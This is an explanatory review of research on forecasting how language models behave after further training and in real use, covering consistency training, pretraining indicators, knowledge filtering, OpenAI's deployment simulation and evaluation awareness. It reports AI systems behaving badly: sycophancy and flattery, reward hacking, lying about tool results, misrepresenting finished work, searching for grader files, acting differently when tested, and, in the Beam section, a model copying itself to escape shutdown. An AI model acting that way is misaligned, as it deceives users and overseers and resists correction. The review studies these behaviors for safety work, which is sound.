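Developers sometimes test a training method on one checkpoint and then use it on another. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that this can mislead them. Consistency training makes a model's answers agree with each other. In some versions, the model learns from its own answers after a procedure selects or revises them. In others, it learns to respond the same way whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue.

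The researchers first gave models specific flaws, including sycophancy (being too ready to agree with the user), reward hacking and emergent misalignment. To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned models on about 20 math problems in which the user's answer was correct and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Next, the researchers applied five kinds of consistency training to flawed copies of Llama 3.1 8B and of its instruction-tuned version. The table shows the average change in how often each flaw appeared, in percentage points.

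| Flaw | Base model | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward hacking | −16.0 | −14.9 |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in reviews | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 |

A trial on the instruction-tuned version would have missed a large increase in sycophancy in the base model. For the other three flaws, the two versions responded in almost the same way, so a trial on either would have predicted the other's response fairly well.

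Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects against the increase in sycophancy. It may, but they did not match the two versions on initial sycophancy, whereas Lu and colleagues did match their checkpoints on refusal. If the instruction-tuned version was already close to its maximum sycophancy rate, for example, that rate had little room to rise. The result is better evidence that a training method's effect depends on the checkpoint than that checkpoints with equal scores will diverge with further training.

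The effect of consistency training also depended on model size. It reduced reward hacking in most runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. With 70-billion-parameter models, none of the ten runs reduced it, and the average rate rose by 23 points. These larger models had only one seed per setting, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### Whether internal tests add information

These checkpoints must differ in their weights, so a test of their internals could in principle detect differences that do not appear in their answers. The evidence that current methods can do this is limited.

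Lu and colleagues ran two internal checks on one seed of their web-text and safety-text copies. DPO had changed the weights of both by almost exactly the same amount, about 0.17% per layer. A measurement along the "refusal direction" between harmful and harmless requests did not clearly separate the copies either. A developer who added this common test to the behavioral ones would still have considered the checkpoints equivalent.

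Yang and colleagues had more success with a method that translates a model's internal state into words. They listed the 20 words closest to that state at several points while the model was refusing a harmful request. A language model then judged which of those words named a harmful goal or a way to achieve it, and counted words for recognizing or preventing harm separately, since a model has to represent a danger in some form to refuse a request that involves it.

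At all three sizes, dangerous words appeared slightly more often on the lists of models with a harmful history. The difference averaged 0.07 words per list for the smallest and largest models and 0.11 for the middle one, or roughly one extra word in every 9 to 15 lists. With a simpler and more common translation method, the difference disappeared in the smallest model and shrank by more than half in the others.

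The three model sizes ranked in the same order on internal difference and on difference in compliance after 200 harmful examples, with the middle-sized model highest on both. The two rankings would match by chance one time in six, so this is only a hint that the internal measure predicts later behavior. A stronger test would use many checkpoints with unknown histories and check whether the internal measure predicts how their behavior changes with further training better than their refusal rates do.

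Intervening on a model can reveal more than passively measuring it. *Representational Inertia* (2026) inserted internal states from base models into their aligned versions and recovered unwanted base-model behavior from most of the aligned models. This shows that the old behavior is still accessible, but not how much of it a customer's fine-tuning would bring back.

For now, a trial run is more direct than any of these internal tests. A developer can apply part of the planned training to a copy of the checkpoint and test the copy again. The fragile Llama would have failed such a trial after one step on instruction data but passed it on math problems, so the trial data have to resemble the data the model will train on. The length of the trial also matters, because a trial of 200 examples on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen models would have shown a 12-point difference that was gone after 800 examples.

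## Predicting capability after fine-tuning from pretraining measurements

Post-training leaves much of what a model knows in place, so capabilities should carry over more reliably than propensities. Accuracy before and after post-training matched closely in the calibration tests, but those models ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters, and many measurements would correctly rank models that differ so much in size. Developers often have to choose between models of the same size, such as ones trained on different mixtures of text.

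### Choosing between models of the same size

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested how well measurements taken before fine-tuning predict performance afterward. They made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by training it on another 100 billion tokens with different objectives, source mixtures and filters. Then they fine-tuned every variant on commonsense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of variants, they checked whether a measurement had correctly predicted which one would do better.

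The usual measurement is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(next token))

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The researchers also tried span-corruption perplexity, which measures how well a model fills in short missing stretches of text. They tried few-shot scores too, which measure accuracy on a task when the prompt includes solved examples. They then trained a small classifier to combine five such measurements. The table shows how often each method picked the better variant.

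| Measurement | Commonsense | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Classifier, on variants it had not trained on | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Choosing the variant with lower perplexity from each pair was correct only 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. By the earlier formula for converting correlations into correct choices, this corresponds to a correlation of about −0.5. Choosing the one with higher perplexity would have worked for these 50 variants, but whether higher or lower perplexity predicts better performance after fine-tuning probably depends on how the candidates differ.

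An early test that matched the later task did not always predict performance on that task well either. Few-shot accuracy on questions answered from memory was slightly worse than chance at predicting accuracy on the same kind of question after fine-tuning, while the few-shot score with documents predicted performance on all three tasks fairly well.

On the same held-out variants, the classifier had an error rate of 25% to 27%, compared with 63% to 69% for perplexity. Its accuracy was close to chance for the fifth of pairs with the most similar performance after fine-tuning, and about 90% for the fifth with the largest difference. This makes it more useful for shortlisting variants than for picking the best one. The best variant was always among its top seven or eight predictions.

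### Why perplexity can work across sizes and fail within one

Perplexity depends on a model's general ability, but also on how closely its training resembled the test. Performance after fine-tuning depends on ability too, and on other influences such as how readily the model adapts. In a simple model,

text prediction score = A + F

score after fine-tuning = A + G,

where A is general ability and F and G are the other influences. If A is independent of both, and F and G have equal variance, the two scores correlate at

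r = (Var A + Cov(F, G)) / (Var A + Var F).

Suppose F and G each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is −2, meaning that choices that help text prediction tend to hurt fine-tuning. Among models of very different sizes, ability might have a variance of 100, so r is 98/104, or 0.94. Among models of one size, ability might have a variance of 1, so r is −1/5, or −0.2. The measurement is the same in both cases, but in the second, ability varies too little to outweigh F and G.

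The variants that Zeng and colleagues compared plausibly fit the second case. Some were trained only to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures. Others were trained to fill gaps in text, which earlier research had linked to better results after fine-tuning.

If this explanation is right, perplexity should predict capability better when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that supports this. Models pretrained on the same data to the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity) had the same capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differed. But the paper also cites research in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

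Even when models are pretrained on the same data, their pretraining loss doesn't perfectly predict their performance after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero during training. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to reason better after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups of models, some with lower loss reasoned worse. Weight decay may change how readily a model adapts, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

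### Rankings after equal preparation

Some models do well on a test because their training data contained more material like it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that this can make one model family look better than another, and proposed fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied this method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuning runs.

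The average Kendall's τ between the benchmarks' rankings then rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks ranked about 88% of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar improvements from a form of reinforcement learning that needs no task training data.

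For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings afterward with an average τ of 0.78. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, so their general ability varied widely, which is why this result does not contradict Zeng and colleagues. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, which tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

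These rankings show what models can achieve after fine-tuning on a task. A company that plans only to prompt a model still needs to test it without fine-tuning.

### Checkpoints from a single training run

Relying on base scores can also lead developers to stop training too soon. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on a 30-billion-parameter model, compares the scores of 23 checkpoints before and after a small round of SFT. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.80 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for the 10 later ones. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, base scores stayed roughly flat while scores after SFT rose from 70.5 to 72.9.

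The base scores of the later checkpoints spanned only 1.2 points, so small fluctuations could easily reorder them. Ranking the checkpoints by how long they had trained would have predicted their order after SFT much better, with a rank correlation of 0.96 in both groups.

Longer pretraining is not always better, though. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3 checkpoints from a period when scores on common benchmarks were stable. They gave two of these checkpoints the same math training, then tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The checkpoint taken at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3%, while the one taken at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%.

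Wen and colleagues picked these two checkpoints using simple prompts that contain a misleading pattern, such as a series of sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer is 8. One checkpoint did consistently well on such prompts and the other consistently badly, so two checkpoints chosen at random would probably differ less.

### How pretraining affects the returns to reinforcement learning

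A forecast of performance after reinforcement learning also has to account for how much of it the model will get. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples that explore possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. They summarized the results as

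R(C) = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀),

where R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt and C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The function f gives the performance at a reference amount C₀ from the pretraining loss L. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C, based on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T.

Loss predicted the level of performance very well. The rank correlation between the two was −0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and −0.99 after a lot. The rate of improvement depended more on the number of pretraining tokens than on model size.

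Because models improve at different rates, a short trial of reinforcement learning can favor the model that would do worse after more training. Suppose two base models have the same loss, and both would solve 40% of puzzles at the reference amount of reinforcement learning. The first gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in training, and the second gains 8. At a hundredth of the reference amount, the first would score 30% and the second 24%. At ten times the reference amount, the first would score 45% and the second 48%.

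The chess models shared one kind of data and one training recipe, and loss should predict best under those conditions. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in math, but their 14 checkpoints all came from a single one-billion-parameter model. The linear formula also stops working as scores approach their maximum.

The content of the pretraining data also affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of improving a 1-billion-parameter model for competition math. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its base score but not its gain from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in math and reasoning increased that gain substantially.

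Measuring after SFT does not reliably solve the problem. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), repeating fewer SFT examples more often can raise post-SFT scores, but high post-SFT scores do not reliably predict the gains from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found no significant correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after reinforcement learning. However, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found that several post-SFT measurements, including hallucination rate, did predict the final performance of a 7-billion-parameter chess model.

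Predicting which individual problems a model will learn to solve is harder still. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), the best signal from the base model had a correlation of only 0.28 with the gains on each problem for one base model and 0.16 for another. The gains of a different post-trained version of the same base model predicted them better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.28.

### Knowledge filtered out before pretraining

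If what a model learns in pretraining largely determines what it can do later, removing knowledge at that stage should have a lasting effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The stricter filter used a list of terms to remove 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

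The researchers measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on related but less dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, with no apparent loss of general knowledge.

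The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards did.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. That text is unlikely to have taught the models the missing biology, so circuit breaking had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it.

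The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt contained it, and no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much data for a fine-tuning attack, although collecting good data for one may be expensive. They tested fairly weak models without instruction tuning, so a stronger model might work out more of what the filter removed.

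Filtering seems to work less well for propensities. Earlier experiments found that removing toxic or harmful text sometimes made models easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents but don't need precise knowledge to be toxic or to try to fulfill a harmful request. Filtering was also the weaker approach in experiments by Sam and colleagues and by Tice and colleagues. Those results are consistent with this idea but don't test it directly.

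### What success and failure show about dangerous capabilities

A capability test gives a lower limit. Apart from guessing and chance variation,

capability ≥ the highest score from any elicitation method tried.

Trying another elicitation method can raise this limit but never lower it. Success therefore shows that a base model has the dangerous capability, but failure may only mean that the elicitation was weak. The best method can also change during training. In *No Second Run*, the prompt format with the highest coding score differed between checkpoints, so the developers used the highest score from all formats.

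A simple test of a pretrained model can miss much of what the model will be able to do after fine-tuning. One of Bansal and colleagues' earliest checkpoints, taken after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, solved about 2% of a set of grade-school math problems when given eight examples. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%, although the model never saw a worked solution during that training. It is unclear how much of the skill the model had before reinforcement learning, but a forecast based on the 2% score would have been wrong either way.

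Some runs from these early checkpoints did not improve at all. A companion blog post, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), explains that the reported results are the best of four seeds. A successful and an unsuccessful run had nearly identical rewards during training, so the rewards did not show that one had failed. A tester who tried only one seed could easily have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

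Sampling many answers takes fewer resources and can also reveal a weak capability. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 32 independent attempts have a 48% chance of including a correct answer (1 − 0.98³²). Bansal and colleagues found that base models with higher success rates over many attempts generally did better after reinforcement learning. On hard chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. Even rare successes on a dangerous task therefore deserve attention.

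A success doesn't show that the finished model will fully retain the capability. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning on math lowered average scores on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points.

A model's failure is stronger evidence that it lacks knowledge when testers have tried more methods, especially fine-tuning on relevant data. Failure after the 10,000 steps of biology training is much better evidence than a low score from a single prompt. But O'Brien and colleagues say that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case, since a different attack might bring out more capability.

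## From tests of the finished model to behavior in use

A test can mispredict how a model behaves in use even if the model isn't trained further. Users write different prompts from testers, products add tools and instructions that the test lacked, and the model may recognize that it is being tested. Fairness researchers and AI companies have measured the gap between test results and behavior in use for models whose weights are final.

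### Bias tests and writing tasks

Lum and colleagues compared short bias tests with longer writing tasks on seven instruction-tuned models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM). In one short test, the models had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in WinoBias sentences. In the other, they continued phrases such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words.

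For the writing tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. Each Llama model wrote 30 texts per task for each of 40 occupations. The researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

They scored the texts with three formulas. For each occupation, let m and f be the shares of male and female texts, and let s and a be the shares that match and contradict the occupation's gender stereotype. Then, averaging over occupations,

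stereotype = average of (s − a)

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

In all three, 0 means no bias. These invented cases show how they differ:

| What the model writes | Stereotype | Neutrality | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the 20 male-dominated jobs, women in the other 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Men in all 40 jobs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Men and women equally often in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

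Lum and colleagues made three short tests by applying the stereotype formula to the pronoun task and the other two formulas to the phrase task. They used the same formulas for the writing, which avoids much of the mismatch that weakened earlier comparisons of intrinsic metrics with applications.

The 13-billion-parameter Llama was the least biased of the three sizes on all three short tests. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only 2 of 9 comparisons (three tasks with three formulas each), whereas choosing a size at random would identify the least biased one in 3 on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar.

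Results from the writing tasks also agreed poorly with each other. On neutrality, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased for the English exercises but not for the stories or profiles, so a company could not have relied on a test of bedtime stories to choose a model for language lessons.

Random variation between texts probably explains little of this. With 30 texts for each of 40 occupations, the standard error of the skew score is at most about 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1. Prompt wording may matter more, and Lum and colleagues did not base their prompts on a systematic review of real requests. Three sizes of one model are also too few to estimate how often a short test would lead a developer to the wrong choice.

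### The evaluation gap

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between test results and real-world performance an "evaluation gap". It describes a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. This fits the distinction between capability and propensity, because the benchmarks mostly measured what the models could do, while the fine-tuning changed how they treated users.

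In another study they cite, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Without knowing how often this happened, we can conclude only that good scores did not rule out such answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that AI agents are consistently less reliable in real tasks than benchmarks suggest.

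### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's tests missed a serious problem in an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, 2025. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

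Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

The A/B test may well have missed the problem because it shared a signal with the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also looks at those ratings in its A/B tests. A model trained to earn approval should score well on them whether its answers are more useful or just more flattering. Unrealistic prompts can't explain the miss, since the test used real people and their own requests.

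OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately before combining them. Each had looked beneficial, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. The separate tests were upstream measurements because they came before the combined model existed.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ratings of single answers can't reveal an effect that builds up over weeks of conversation.

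After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. These should help catch another sycophantic update, but not a problem that nobody has thought to test for.

### Replaying real conversations

A more general approach is to see what a new model does in ordinary conversations before anyone uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

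1. They randomly sample conversations between users and the current model. They keep each one up to a user's message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers freeze the grading instructions for each known kind of misbehavior, including any that the audit has just found. A language model then grades every reply by these instructions, and the share of replies with a given problem becomes the forecast.
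5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They also excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of the models' use.

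They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hateful text, or harmful treatment of users, such as encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common. They compared it with adversarially selected prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used these prompts in its safety reports, but the prompts covered only nine kinds of harmful content.

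The comparison covered 27 cases across three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the adversarial prompts did so in 7.

The five cases where only the simulation was right all involved extremism or violent wrongdoing. Every model had scored 0% on the adversarial extremism prompts, so those prompts could not have revealed any change. In real use, the extremism rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Rates this low depend on very few cases. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8, for example, is about two replies in a sample of about 200,000.

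For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the adversarial prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than guessing. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the adversarial prompts 16 times. These totals are a better guide to how useful the forecasts would be before release than results split by size of change, because a developer learns which changes were large only after release.

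The simulation also predicts how often each problem will occur. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 across all 20 problems and three releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

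The high correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it appears, because it comes mostly from differences in how common the problems are, which hardly change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between the forecast and actual rates, but using GPT-5.2's actual rates as the forecast gives 0.87. Correlations across occupations within one model likewise come mostly from stable differences between the occupations.

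Williams and colleagues tested this simpler forecast directly. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases that later occurred. The simulation did better than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 problems, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). These examples show why, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Problem | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
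|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have missed this increase. But the simulation predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, and they became more common. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

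Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous rate did for 8 of the 11 problems whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a developer would have to act on the forecast before knowing which rates will change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least that factor, but the real rate moved in the predicted direction in only five. Eight cases are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but they do show that a large predicted change may not happen.

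Only the forecasts the team registered before GPT-5.4's release could have helped OpenAI decide whether to release the model. Those forecasts did not predict rates significantly better than the adversarial prompts did (p = 0.13). After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. The new forecasts did predict rates significantly better (p = 0.006), but their advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047) after the team corrected an error that had weakened the adversarial-prompt forecasts.

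### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' prompts change between models or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. If F is the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the real rate, then

F / R = (F / S) × (S / R).

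The first factor shows the effect of different prompts, since the model and the simulated environment stay the same. The second shows the effect of the environment, since the prompts now come from the right period. In an invented example, if F is 10, S is 20 and R is 40, each factor is one half and the forecast is four times too low. If R were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel out and the forecast would be exactly right.

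The largest errors came more from the simulated environment than from the prompts. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the real product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers can work on a simulation's realism, whereas they can't know in advance what users will ask.

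The prompts a model receives still affect how often it misbehaves. In a typical category, the weekly rate of misbehavior varied more during a single model's deployment than it did between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation, so it may not all be due to users. Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on conversations from long periods but later concluded that the most recent ones would probably have worked better.

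Agents are harder to simulate because what they do depends on files, websites and other systems that change constantly. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model produce the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time of that conversation, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

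They then showed another model pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked it to find the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the added information and in 49.5% with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior when it worked with the simulated tools were similar to those in real use.

### New and rare problems

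Deployment simulation might also reveal problems that developers have not anticipated. The researchers found that their audit would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is the only new kind of misbehavior they know of from the period, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of how well the audit would find rarer kinds.

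After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of behavior. The researchers assumed that they would notice any behavior that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A behavior with a rate of 1 in 35,000 conversations would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, new behaviors above that rate are unlikely, but the audit can't rule out rarer ones.

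According to OpenAI, the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. Adversarial tests are still necessary for such failures, even though they poorly predict how often failures occur in ordinary use.

### Evaluation awareness

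Another advantage of a realistic test is that the model is less likely to recognize that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable.

The size of the problem depends both on how often a model notices a test and on how much it then changes its behavior. If w is the share of test cases it notices,

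measured rate = w × (rate when it notices) + (1 − w) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model recognizes half of its test cases as tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The measured rate would be 3%. In real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 5%.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being evaluated. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade it.

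| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | States that it is being tested | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The simulated conversations were about as hard to identify as real ones, partly because the simulation used GPT-5.2's own earlier conversations. A simulation may be easier to detect when the new model continues a conversation that an older model began.

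The first column doesn't measure how often awareness affects behavior. The separate copy was asked to look for tests, and it often relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested. The other two columns come closer to measuring the effect on behavior, but they include only awareness that appears in the written reasoning.

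Evaluation awareness is only one source of error. The forecast for calculator hacking was far too low even though the model showed very little evaluation awareness in the simulation.

### Measurements on Beam

Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, developed by Reflection. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats "evaluability", whether tests before release can be trusted to reflect later behavior, as a safety property in itself. Reflection had another language model search Beam's reasoning and answers for statements that Beam was being tested. It then compared the results on its own safety tests with those on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

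On most of the safety tests, Beam's output included mentions of being tested about as often as it did on the WildChat prompts, and significantly less often than the output of another open model, Inkling 1T. The exception was the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On that test, Beam's output sometimes described the user as attempting a jailbreak. Reflection thinks this may be useful, since recognizing an attack may help the model resist it.

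Reflection notes that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The comparison also uses conversations from 2023 and 2024, because Beam had no users yet, and it covers only one group of tests. In a separate test of DNA design, Beam was among the models that most often searched their environment for files suggesting graders or expected answers. It found nothing useful, but the low rates on the conversational tests evidently did not mean that it ignored grading elsewhere.

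The report's tests for loss of control show how much a rate can depend on the choice of scenarios. Reflection ran 20 trials of each of 16 scenarios in which Beam had an opportunity to escape human control, and excluded trials in which Beam appeared to recognize the test. Three scenarios tested whether Beam would keep itself running without permission. Beam clearly violated the limits in about 30% of these trials, but every violation came from one scenario, and the rate would have been zero without it. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before finishing its work and began copying itself to an outside workspace.

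Low rates can be misleading too. Several other models never tried to copy themselves in that scenario, but the transcripts show that they had not noticed the shutdown would interrupt their work. A more capable model with the same tendencies might notice and behave differently. Neither Beam's 30% rate nor the other models' 0% rate is an estimate of how often models would try to copy themselves in use, because nobody knows how often users would create a similar situation.

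Reflection is also having Beam run a real vending business in its New York office, with spending limits and human approval for bank transfers. The ongoing experiment will measure what Beam attempts as well as what it achieves, since the limits would block some harmful actions.

### Forecasts from public conversations

OpenAI can replay its users' conversations, but outside researchers usually have no access to them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations from WildChat could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 problems in those replies with the rates in real use.

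The correlation was 0.65. Since common problems again differ greatly from rare ones, the average rank correlation between models on each problem is more useful. It was 0.57, so the public data contained information about differences between models. In the main study's comparison of three models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations.

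Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for the dishonesty-related problems rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect from a confident answer without seeing the doubt in the reasoning.

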